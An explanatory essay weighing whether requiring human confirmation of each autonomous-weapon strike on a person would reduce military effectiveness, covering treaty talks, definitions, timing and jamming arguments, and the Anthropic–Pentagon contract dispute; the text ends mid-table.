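# Would requiring human confirmation of strikes on people cost military effectiveness?

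## What a confirmation rule would require, and of which weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Examples include landmines, automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and some newer drones that circle over an area until their sensors find a target. For about ten years, states have argued over how to regulate such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Some states, humanitarian bodies and experts want a confirmation rule, which would require a person to approve each strike on a human being before the weapon uses force.

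A rule requiring human confirmation is still only a proposal. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the treaty's group of government experts, told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* that on 4 September 2026 the group had agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, had already counted over 70 states ready to negotiate from the group's text, but the review conference in November did not open negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that Russia refused the word "negotiate" and that states settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". People who argue about whether a confirmation rule would reduce military effectiveness often have different rules in mind.

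### What makes a weapon autonomous

The main definitions of an autonomous weapon agree that it can select targets without human intervention. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American practice, defines it as a weapon that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same words. The legal scholar Aurel Sari, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core".

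According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an autonomous weapon selects a target by comparing sensor readings of heat, shape, speed, weight or radio emissions with a "target profile", a generalised description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike. Artificial intelligence may do the matching, but so can a pressure plate. The person who switched the weapon on did not choose the particular object or person that sets it off, and probably will not know in advance when or where that will happen. Autonomy in other functions, such as a drone's navigation or a missile's ability to lock on to a target someone has already picked, does not by itself make something an autonomous weapon.

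Writers still often use these labels inconsistently. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what an autonomous weapon is. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, classifies a self-aiming rifle as "on the loop", the usual name for weapons that act by themselves while a person watches. But the rifle in its example will not fire until a human has selected the target, so the Pentagon would call it semi-autonomous, and it would satisfy a confirmation rule.

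Another source of confusion is the difference between what a weapon can do and how it is used. According to a United Nations transcript of the experts' last session, the chair said on record that their characterisation turns on what a system "is capable of". Under that reading, a drone with one setting that waits for approval and another that does not counts as autonomous even if its operators approve every shot. A confirmation rule governs use, so the same drone could comply with it on the first setting and break it on the second.

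### Four ways to place a person

Armed forces can put a human being at four different points, and much of the dispute turns on which of them is acceptable.

| Arrangement | Who picks the individual target | What happens if no one acts after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of each strike | A person, perhaps from software's suggestions | The weapon holds fire |
| Human supervision | The weapon | The weapon fires |
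| Advance approval | The weapon, within set limits of area, time and target type | The weapon fires until the limits run out |
| No involvement after activation | The weapon | The weapon fires for as long as it works |

Confirmation and supervision both put a person in front of a screen with a button, but they differ in what happens when that person fails to act. A distracted or overloaded operator lets a target escape under a confirmation rule, but lets a strike go ahead when supervising an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's definition of supervision requires that operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is hard to do if the weapon fires quickly. *Warfare* gives the example of a sentry gun that someone can always switch off. The entry still classes the gun as fully autonomous, because a person watches and reacts so much more slowly than it does.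 It concludes that the difference between supervised and fully autonomous weapons is generally one of degree.

Under advance approval, a human makes the decision when activating the weapon. A commander might authorise attacks on tanks in a certain valley for the next two hours, and the weapon then finds the tanks. The ICRC holds that each such attack begins when the human activates the system, and that the commander must therefore judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make in that area and period would be lawful. Someone may supervise the weapon after that, or nobody may be watching. Its limits distinguish advance approval from the bottom row of the table. A mine buried years ago that will still explode under whoever treads on it, for example, has no end time and no one attending to it.

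Supporters of a confirmation rule would need to say whether an operator may approve a group of people at once or must approve each person separately. The Pentagon treats a weapon as semi-autonomous when an operator has selected "individual targets or specific target groups". A specific group means a discrete one, such as a particular formation of tanks, and not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. The UN chair drew the same line between a formation that the attackers have identified and a category within which the system chooses. Applied to people, this standard would let an operator approve an attack on the eight soldiers now crossing a field and leave the weapons to divide the targets among themselves. A strict rule would require eight approvals, which is roughly eight times the work for the operator.

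### People, objects and the cases in between

A confirmation rule covers anti-personnel strikes, meaning attacks whose intended target is a person. It does not cover anti-materiel strikes, whose intended target is an object such as a missile, drone, vehicle or building, even if people may be inside or near it. American policy already draws a similar line. The Department of Defense waives its senior review for certain supervised defensive weapons only if they engage "materiel targets".

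The line between targeting people and targeting objects depends on what sets the weapon off, not on who dies. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty language on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents persons. Weapons aimed at objects also kill the people in and around them, an ICRC observation that Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, stressed in its 2019 policy note *Targeting people*. The note supports a ban on targeting people with autonomous weapons but argues that such a ban is not enough by itself.

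This test is fairly easy to apply to a tank with a crew of four. The target profile describes a tank, so the strike is anti-materiel even if it kills the crew. Softer vehicles are harder cases. The ICRC gives the example of utility trucks taken over by soldiers, which look the same to a sensor as trucks carrying fleeing civilians. A confirmation rule limited to human targets would not cover an autonomous attack on those trucks, however many people were in them.

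If a weapon's software looks for a machine gun, a gunner beside it is legally a bystander, even if the strike kills him, and the rule does not apply. If the software waits until it detects a person behind the gun, that person's presence triggers the strike and the rule applies. Two drones could therefore hit the same spot with the same result, but the rule would cover only one of them because of a small difference in software. This gives a force under the rule an incentive to describe its targets as equipment.

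The rule is hardest to apply to a strike on a drone operator in a building, because the attacker means to kill a person but the weapon may be aimed at an object. It may home on the operator's radio transmitter, which is an object. It may instead strike a building that someone has marked on a map, in which case a person has chosen the target and the weapon is not acting autonomously. The strike is both autonomous and plainly anti-personnel only if the software searches the rooms for people. The ICRC would address much of this problem with a separate restriction, under which autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships, and not a hotel that is temporarily housing troops. A confirmation rule alone has no such limit. The more a force can achieve by targeting objects, the less the rule would reduce its effectiveness or protect people.

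### One attack, step by step

Suppose a small armed drone is watching a gap in a tree line, and two soldiers start to cross.

1. **Detect.** The camera picks up two warm, moving shapes.
2. **Identify.** Software classifies them as people and, with more or less confidence, as enemy soldiers.
3. **Decide.** Someone, or the software, settles that these two are to be attacked.
4. **Release.** The drone drops its munition or begins its dive.
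5. **Guide.** The weapon steers towards them, correcting as they move.
6. **Hit.**

Confirmation belongs at the third step, and the other five can be automatic. Under the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, machines may acquire, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon in, as long as the operator decides what to attack. The order of the steps can vary, because some munitions are launched before anyone has found a target and approval then has to reach them in flight.

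The rule adds a confirmation delay, *C*, while the drone sends its picture, an operator becomes free to look, and the operator decides. Let *T* be the time an unconfirmed attack takes from detection to impact, and let *W* be the engagement window, the time between detecting a target and losing the chance to strike it, or being struck by it. An unconfirmed attack arrives in time if *T* ≤ *W*, and a confirmed one if *T* + *C* ≤ *W*, so the delay makes a strike too late only when *T* ≤ *W* < *T* + *C*.

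Suppose, for illustration, that *T* is 12 seconds and *C* is 15. The rule then saves only soldiers who need at least 12 seconds but less than 27 to reach cover. Faster soldiers would escape without the rule, and slower ones would be hit despite it. This range may overstate the loss, because the drone can fly closer while the operator is looking, so part of the delay overlaps with time the attack needed anyway. The speed objection depends on how many real targets fall within the range, which has to be measured.

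A confirmation rule allows terminal guidance, the software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen, so long as the weapon reaches that target. But a targeted soldier may drop his rifle and raise his hands during the weapon's dive, and the ICRC points out that a person can go from lawful target to protected within seconds. With confirmation, the time between the last required human judgement and impact is roughly the flight time, whereas with advance approval it can be hours.

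A homing munition's seeker may also lose the person it was aimed at and lock onto someone else. The Pentagon classifies "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous if their users follow procedures that maximise the probability that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view. A confirmation rule would need to tolerate a similar risk, or it would ban many ordinary homing munitions from use against people.

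### Three proposals that people run together

A confirmation rule governs the approval of strikes, while a prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons bans a type of weapon. A general duty of human control covers all autonomous weapons, whatever they attack, and leaves open how people exercise that control.

A general duty of human control has advanced furthest in the negotiations. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the experts' report of September 2026 affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. This is much weaker than requiring a human to approve each strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the negotiators to keep measures including an assurance that only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the system. A weapon could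 meet both conditions and still select which people to attack. Turkey stated that the references to control should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told the preparatory meeting that states should decide the forms and methods of control. Governments can therefore accept a duty of human control and continue to rely on advance approval.

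The anti-personnel ban is a separate request, and the experts did not adopt it. The ICRC complained in August that the draft contained no prohibition on systems that target humans directly, and the chair's summary of the agreed elements includes none.

In practice, a ban on weapons that select human targets by themselves would have much the same effect as a confirmation rule. Requiring a person to approve every strike on a human being would prohibit such weapons, and under the ban a person would have to select the target of every such strike. An argument that a confirmation rule would cripple an army is therefore equally an argument against the ban, and the ban's supporters cannot dismiss it as aimed at a different idea.

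The ICRC's proposal overlaps with a confirmation rule but goes further. It would forbid states to "develop and use" such weapons, so a drone with a mode for attacking people without human approval could be illegal even in storage. Under a confirmation rule, the drone would be illegal only when someone switched that mode on. This difference affects how fast a state could abandon the restriction in a crisis and how far its enemies would trust it.

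### What "military effectiveness" means

Judging whether a confirmation rule reduces military effectiveness requires deciding what to measure and what to compare. The fair comparison is between the same weapon with and without confirmation. Four quantities cover the main objections.

"Targets struck in time" is the share of detected targets that a force hits before the engagement window closes. People who object that human approval is too slow are claiming that it lowers this share, and the inequality above is the way to test that claim.

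A weapon that is fast enough against one target can fail against thirty, because the number it can handle at once depends on how many decisions the available operators can make. If each decision takes ten seconds, one operator can make six a minute. The objection concerns saturation attacks, which present more simultaneous threats than a defence can handle one by one, and swarms, which are groups of drones or robots that coordinate with one another. Many drones with a pilot each are not a swarm. The Pentagon's waiver from review for supervised defences covers "time-critical or saturation attacks", so its drafters evidently thought machines need latitude when attacks are fast or numerous. The waiver applies only to defences that target objects. That does not prove that the need never arises against people, but it does show that the drafters thought it most routine against objects.

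A weapon's ability to work when cut off can be measured as the share of missions it completes with no link to its operator. Without a link, the confirmation delay has no upper limit. Under the rule, a drone that loses its link can finish a strike that someone has already approved, but it cannot begin a new one on a person. The Department of Defense lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of weapon failure, so losing the link is a recognized risk.

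The last of the four measures is a force's strength relative to its opponent, the only one a force cannot assess by looking at itself alone. A rule that slowed both armies equally might not change the balance between them. The objection is that one side will obey the rule and the other will not. How much this matters depends on how much the obedient side loses on the other three measures, and on whether its enemy can use that loss to take ground or kill soldiers.

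## The case that a confirmation rule would lose fights

Opponents of a confirmation rule expect it to hurt a force on all four measures. Different people make different parts of the case, but the parts fit together into one argument:

1. Some targets escape, or shoot, before a person can look at them and decide.
2. A large drone force can find targets faster than its operators can approve strikes on them.
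3. Approval has to reach the weapon over a link, usually by radio, and an enemy can jam radio.
4. A force under the rule will therefore miss some targets that the same weapons would otherwise have hit.
5. Some enemies will not follow the rule, so they will not pay this price.
6. A force that follows the rule alone is therefore weaker against those enemies than it would be without it.

Slow decisions, too few operators and jammed links each lead to step 4 independently, so showing that operators usually decide in time does not answer the point about jamming.

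### Speed, numbers and links

The claim that people decide too slowly is most persuasive when the target is about to fire. Suppose an armed robot is escorting a patrol, and a gunman steps out of a doorway and raises his rifle. The robot might fire within two seconds. If an operator needs another ten seconds to receive the picture, understand it and approve the shot, the gunman can shoot at the patrol during that time. Training and better screens would shorten the delay but not remove it.

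The shortage of operators would matter most in a large attack. If several hundred drones find 300 soldiers in the same minute, and each decision takes ten seconds, the attacker needs 50 operators to keep up. Drones are cheap to mass-produce, while trained operators are expensive and scarce, so the rule would limit a force's striking power to what its operators could confirm. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, applied this argument to defense in comments to the news site Pirate Wires (2026). He described hundreds of drones attacking a base at night while its troops slept, and said no human could fend off such an attack.

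Jamming differs from the other two problems because the enemy controls it. The enemy has to shoot down or hide from a drone that needs no link, but one jammer can hold up every drone in range that must wait for approval. The enemy would also know from the published rule that jamming works. Ukraine, where both armies jam drone links, is the usual example.

### Obeying the rule alone

Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, and Colonel Christopher Korpela, who directs its robotics research centre, make the most direct case that restraint would be one-sided. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*, written before the Pentagon's 2023 directive, they argue that states regulate weapons successfully only when they share a political interest in doing so, and that they currently do not. In their view, a treaty would bind only the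 states that joined it, and many of those investing most heavily would stay out. Law-abiding states would give up a technology that "could be decisive" in a war that depends on speed and accuracy. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, has raised a similar worry about opponents whose machines decide faster.

Nasu and Korpela add that a ban on autonomy would be inhumane, because drones in a swarm could share images and break off an attack when one detected civilians, and precise weapons at close range would need less explosive. This is a weak objection to a confirmation rule, which would still let a machine call off a strike, though it may be a good argument against banning autonomy altogether.

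*UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) lists Russia, the United States and Israel as opponents of a binding treaty at November's review conference. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. But a government can oppose a treaty without accepting any of the four claims. Russia and Turkey, for instance, resisted strict readings of human control to keep their freedom to decide, which they could want without believing that human approval is too slow. American officials have made the military argument in more detail, mostly in a dispute with a company.

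### The lives of one's own soldiers

Objectors also argue that forgoing autonomy leads to the deaths of soldiers whom the weapons would protect. Soldiers under fire may be killed while a weapon waits for confirmation, as with the gunman in the doorway. They may also have to do what a machine is not allowed to do. Suppose a unit wants to send a robot into a concrete building where enemy fighters are hiding, and the walls block the robot's radio. Under the rule, the robot could look around but not shoot anyone it found, so the commander might have to send people in. The rule also requires operators, and those who work within short radio range of the front are targets.

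Besides the concern about striking targets in time, this argument has a moral side. A commander has a duty to the soldiers under his command, and a rule that protects enemy soldiers by putting his own at greater risk needs a strong justification. Michael relied on this intuition in a podcast interview reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, when he asked "who could oppose" a laser that autonomously shot down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

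Hardly anyone would oppose letting a gun fire on drones automatically, and a confirmation rule would allow it because drones are objects. The rule would apply if the attackers were people. If forty raiders rush a base on foot at night, a gun that fires on them automatically may save soldiers who would die while an operator was still working out who was running towards the fence.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

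The clearest recent dispute over these arguments began with a software contract. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model that US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

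Michael argued from military need and the difficulty of predicting it. He told Pirate Wires that he had inherited 25 pages of prohibitions, including one on planning strikes with bombs or missiles. Besides the drone attack on the base, he raised with Anthropic the example of a hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond, when a person could not tell the warhead from a decoy by eye. He said the company offered an exception each time. He replied that he could not foresee every exception a department of three million people would need or, as SecurityWeek reported, everything it might use AI for over the next 20 years. He also wanted a supplier that would help the military build autonomous swarms to compete with China and would not back out halfway.

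Anthropic's main reason was reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not object to military work as such, and in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) he stressed that the company had been the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified American networks. But he wrote, in words quoted in Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), that current systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and could not be trusted to show the judgment of trained troops. According to the district court, he told Michael that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers if it preferred.

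The two arguments are compatible, because an army may well need a kind of autonomy that nobody can yet supply safely. Michael was mostly describing what the military will need, and Amodei was mostly describing what current models can do.

Emails released in court at the end of June 2026 show how little room there was for compromise. *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Michael called Amodei's guardrails "just not workable" and denied that the Pentagon distinguishes defensive from offensive weapons. Amodei objected that the Pentagon's draft wording seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

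The two sides still dispute one conversation. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that Amodei's answer to the missile question in December 2025 outraged Michael. Michael says he was told to call the company whenever he needed an exception, which would be absurd with a missile 90 seconds away. Anthropic called that account "patently false". The district court found no evidence that the company had sought any say in operations beyond its usage terms.

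Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept the Pentagon's terms, and the company refused the day before the deadline. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and accused the company of putting troops in danger. Hegseth made the same argument more bluntly, accusing it of placing "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives". He also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of sensitive defence work. Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Michael.

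The courts have split. On 27 August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but noted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a separate designation under a different law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the department "reasonably feared" the company might alter Claude's design to block uses the department considered authorised. Anthropic replied that it cannot switch off a model once the military has it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training and the military cannot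 keep using old ones. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, so the designation upheld in September stands for now.

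Much of the dispute was about who may set limits on military use, and neither court decided whether armies need autonomous weapons. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank that sides with the Pentagon, objects to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses". That objection doesn't apply to a treaty or a statute. If a law required human confirmation of strikes on people, unconfirmed strikes would be unlawful, and a contract for "all lawful uses" would not cover them.

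The dispute also concerned all fully autonomous weapons, whatever they attack. Like the drones, the missile in Michael's other main example falls outside a confirmation rule. His complaint about exceptions applies better to such a rule. Nobody can list in advance every situation in which a force may need to attack people without waiting, and a rule written now would still apply in situations its drafters had not imagined.

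Restrictions also make operations harder to plan. The military blogger CDR Salamander (2026), in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, compares Anthropic's terms to the "national caveats" he had to plan around in Kabul, where governments limited what their own troops could do. In one district, he writes, only 100 of the 2,500 allied troops could go on combat missions. A drone that may attack trucks by itself but needs approval to attack the soldiers beside them would have a similar caveat, and planners would have to allow for it every time.

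### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth plans a Pentagon command for these weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command, called AUTOWARCOM in *The Pentagon’s autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new* (Tucker, 2026). According to *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026), the command should start work in late 2027 and will promote the use of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed services.

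A new command does not by itself change who approves a strike. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon's design must leave the people who command and operate it room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not require a person to confirm each attack, so the command's weapons could in principle attack people on advance approval, subject to the Pentagon's senior review. The main alternative to a fixed rule is to set the level of autonomy according to the risk, and Michael said in March that the military was developing procedures for this. Shooting at a missile in space, which he considers low-risk, would need little human involvement, and an attack in a crowded town would presumably need much more. Officials could also change the level for any mission, which appeals to commanders but worries people who want a guarantee of human confirmation.

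### What the claims must show about strikes on people

Every one of the objectors' claims could be true of missile defence and still fail against a rule limited to human targets.

Anyone who argues that confirmation delays would lose fights needs cases where the delay alone lets an enemy soldier escape and his escape matters. The attacker loses little if the drone finds the same soldier in his trench five minutes later, but may lose a crew if the soldier fires an anti-tank missile in the meantime.

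The claim about numbers holds only if an army runs short of operators before it runs short of anything else. If it is already short of drones, munitions or detected targets, removing the operators would not let it strike more people. Objectors also need to say whether they assume that operators may approve groups of people or must approve each person.

Jamming supports the case against a confirmation rule only in missions where the link fails before anyone has approved a target. The weapon must also distinguish enemy soldiers from everyone else well enough that a commander would let it attack people on its own. If no commander would, the rule makes no difference when the link drops.

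To show that a side is worse off when only it obeys the rule, objectors have to show that its enemy can exploit these losses. They also have to show that the side could not make up for them with, for instance, more operators, links that are harder to jam, or autonomous attacks on the enemy's vehicles and drones.

The argument about soldiers' lives depends on the net number of deaths. Waiting for confirmation may get some soldiers killed, but an operator may save others by refusing a mistaken strike, because a weapon that searches for people carrying rifles will also find its own side's infantry.

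## The case for human approval, strike by strike or in advance

People who want a human decision behind every attack on a person disagree about when someone has to make it. Some want a human to confirm each strike on a person but would let machines attack objects without confirmation. Others prefer advance approval, in which a commander sets the limits of an attack and the weapon finds the individual targets.

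### Approve strikes on people, automate against objects

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst and author of *Army of None* (2018), makes the military argument for a confirmation rule in his slides *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*. Machines often beat people at narrow tasks, he argues, but they can fail badly outside the conditions they were designed for, and the same fault can appear in every copy of a weapon at once. An army should therefore keep a person in the decision unless it has a strong reason not to. Scharre lists two such reasons, speed and the loss of communications with an uncrewed vehicle.

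The case for human approval also depends on where speed matters. According to Scharre, at least 30 countries have defences that fire by themselves under human supervision, such as the Aegis system on warships and the Patriot missile battery. These weapons protect bases and vehicles from incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft, which may leave only seconds to respond. The people supervising them are on the spot. Soldiers on foot are slower, and a drone can often keep watching them while an operator decides. If machine speed is needed mainly against fast objects, requiring approval only for strikes on people gives up little of the speed that militaries need.

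In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, Scharre (2024) considers a ban on all autonomous weapons futile because their military value is too great. He proposes banning those that target people, arguing that the harm these weapons do "far exceeds their military value". Many fighters wear no uniform, and software would struggle to tell a combatant from a farmer holding a rifle to protect his land, or a real surrender from a feigned one. Scharre explains the harm in some detail but does not estimate these weapons' military value.

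Zając (2022), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, opposes a general ban on autonomous weapons. *Beyond Deadlock* argues that most of their advantage would come from attacking equipment, so giving up attacks on people would be "a small price to pay" for an easier legal problem. Zając does not measure that advantage. The legal problem is easier because most tanks and aircraft remain lawful targets even after their occupants surrender or are incapacitated, and warships surrender in ways that a machine can recognise. A soldier can stop being a lawful target in many ways, some of them hard to see. Zając would still let autonomous weapons attack targets that commanders had explicitly marked. He also prefers a renewable moratorium to a permanent ban, because nobody knows whether software will eventually meet the legal standard. A moratorium would also sacrifice less military advantage,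 since states could drop the restriction if the technology improved.

The argument has a more serious gap. Stopping missiles requires faster decisions than striking people, but jamming cuts off a drone hunting infantry as easily as one hunting tanks. Scharre writes in his own essay that the small drones both sides in Ukraine use against troops and vehicles could be made autonomous so that they kept working when jammed, and he says this is why autonomous drones are so valuable.

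To show that the rule would reduce military effectiveness only slightly, its defenders must therefore also argue that a force without communication links could still do most of what it needs to. It could finish strikes that an operator had already approved and keep attacking objects rather than people. Israel's Harpy drone already searches for enemy radars and dives on them without further orders, and a similar weapon could hunt jammers. Whether that would be enough depends on how much of the fighting is against infantry with few vehicles or transmitters to attack.

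### Arguments from law and ethics

The humanitarian organisations base their case much less on military value. Since May 2021, the ICRC has recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In an October 2025 position paper setting out its legal reasoning, it argues that a commander can hardly judge in advance whether every strike on a person will be lawful, because a person's legal status often depends on what their actions mean.

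A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them keeps his protection from attack, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as he is doing so. The two thefts might look identical on camera. A soldier laying down his rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it to fire. Governments disagree about whether a white flag means surrender or a request to talk. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of illegal strikes. Using them in large numbers could also amount to denial of quarter, the crime of fighting so as to leave no survivors, if they kept hitting soldiers who were already wounded or surrendering.

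The paper argues that a ban would fit present practice, because armies typically use autonomous weapons against objects. That is only weak evidence that a ban would preserve military effectiveness. Armies may have kept to objects because they saw little use in attacking people this way, or because the software was not yet good enough. The paper also points out that bans on anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers did not stop states from developing anti-vehicle mines and lasers for use against equipment. The law can therefore restrict weapons used against people without ending the whole technology, but giving up the anti-personnel versions may still have reduced military effectiveness.

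The organisation Article 36 objects to how autonomous weapons come to kill people, even lawful targets, because a pre-programmed profile leaves no room for a person to decide against attacking someone who fits it. It also discusses "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of men whose behaviour matched a pattern associated with terrorism but whose identities were unknown, as evidence of how badly such patterns fit the legal definition of a target. Yet humans took part in all of those strikes. The value of a confirmation rule therefore depends on what the operator has to decide, because an operator who only confirms that a man matches a bad profile adds a delay and very little protection.

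Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) goes further than a confirmation rule and calls for a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. Most of its case concerns law, accountability and morality, but it also answers the objection that a ban would give up military advantages. It argues that weapons that wait for human approval can be just as precise and also keep soldiers away from danger, and that simpler automatic systems can handle missile defence. It treats speed and independence from a radio link as dangers, because very fast weapons could escalate a conflict and nobody could override a weapon that had no link. It also argues that any lead would be short-lived once other countries copied the technology.

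The point about precision is sound, because a person can approve a strike and leave the aiming to a machine. The reply about lost communication links does not answer the objection. An army that cannot use a weapon when it is out of contact still loses some strikes, though using it then may well be dangerous.

Some officers share the moral view. In 2017 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he wanted to keep humans in decisions to take lethal action, in remarks quoted in Scharre's slides. But a year earlier Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, had warned that others would not be so constrained and the United States would be at a "fundamental disadvantage".

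Proof that the rule loses battles could change Scharre's conclusion, because he weighs harm against military value. It would matter much less to the ICRC, which argues that most such strikes could not be made reliably lawful, or to Article 36, which thinks the process itself is wrong.

### Approve the attack in advance

Suppose a commander expects enemy infantry to cross a strip of abandoned farmland tonight. Under advance approval, she checks what her side knows about the strip, including whether any civilians remain and whether friendly patrols are due back through it. She then authorises drones to attack armed people within two square kilometres for the next 40 minutes. The drones search for, choose and strike targets without further approval from her. When the time runs out, they return or disarm themselves.

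The best argument for this arrangement is that commanders already authorise attacks on people they cannot see. An artillery officer who shells a trench does not approve each casualty. On this view, the law requires only that the person ordering the attack know enough to expect it to be lawful. A drone that strikes only armed people in the strip might also kill fewer bystanders than a barrage across all of it. Advance approval works without a radio link and does not need an operator for every few targets, so it directly answers the objections about jamming and numbers in a way that strike-by-strike approval cannot.

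The comparison with artillery is imperfect. A gunner picks the place and the moment, and the shell lands soon afterwards. With the drones, the commander knows neither exactly where they will strike nor when, and the facts she relied on become less reliable with every minute. Tight limits reduce this difference, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Let *r* be the number of protected people (civilians, medics, the wounded, soldiers giving up) who enter each square kilometre per hour, *A* the area, *t* the time, and *m* the chance that the weapon wrongly attacks such a person. The expected number of wrongful strikes is then

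*r* × *A* × *t* × *m*.

With invented but plausible values of one protected person per square kilometre every four hours and *m* at 30 per cent, the 40-minute mission produces an average of 0.1 wrongful strikes, or one every ten missions. If the drones stay up for 12 hours, the average rises to 1.8 per mission.

Tighter limits on area and time cap the total harm, but they also reduce the number of enemy soldiers the weapons find, so the ratio of wrongful strikes to lawful ones does not improve. To improve that ratio, a commander needs a place and time where protected people are rare compared with enemy soldiers, or software that makes fewer mistakes. The commander's knowledge of who is in the area therefore limits the value of advance approval.

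The two kinds of approval can be combined. Scharre's essay proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a minimum standard for all others. Under that standard, someone would need enough specific information about the target, the weapon, the surroundings and the context to judge an attack lawful before authorising it, and each use would be limited in geography, time and target. Scharre thus accepts advance approval for attacks on objects but not on people.

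### Why American policy asks for "appropriate" judgment

The Pentagon has avoided choosing between strike-by-strike approval and approval in advance. Its directive has called only for "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012, and the 2023 revision kept those words. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon but sets requirements such as realistic testing and training.

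The vagueness is deliberate. Tan cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. He writes that it also depends on what the weapon does, how much time there is to engage and how the system might fail. On this reasoning, a fixed rule would be too weak in some places and too strict in others. For example, approving every shot may be appropriate in a town but pointless for a ship under missile attack in mid-ocean.

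Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not make clear which level of human judgment is appropriate or who will determine it. The criticism is fair because, under the standard, officers must consider the level, but they are never required to have a person approve a strike. An official could decide that approval at activation is enough for attacks on infantry in open country without contradicting the standard.

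Congress may make the standard more definite. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting in June would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and spell out some of what that involves. Systems would have to allow for supervision, give people a way to intervene or stop an attack, and keep records of the data and logic by which they selected targets. A weapon could meet all these requirements and still choose which people to attack while an operator watches. Both sides of the argument could use the records to find out how often machines picked targets that a person would have refused.

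### Different control for different weapons and places

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, the Italian academics Amoroso and Tamburrini try to remove the vagueness without losing the flexibility. They propose strict control as the default, with lower levels allowed only where states have agreed on an exception for a particular kind of mission, place and weapon. They distinguish five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

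| Who does what | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it | Meets a confirmation rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere | Yes |
| Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | Everywhere | Yes |
| Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Targets planned in advance, or places such as deserts and the high seas with no civilians | Yes |
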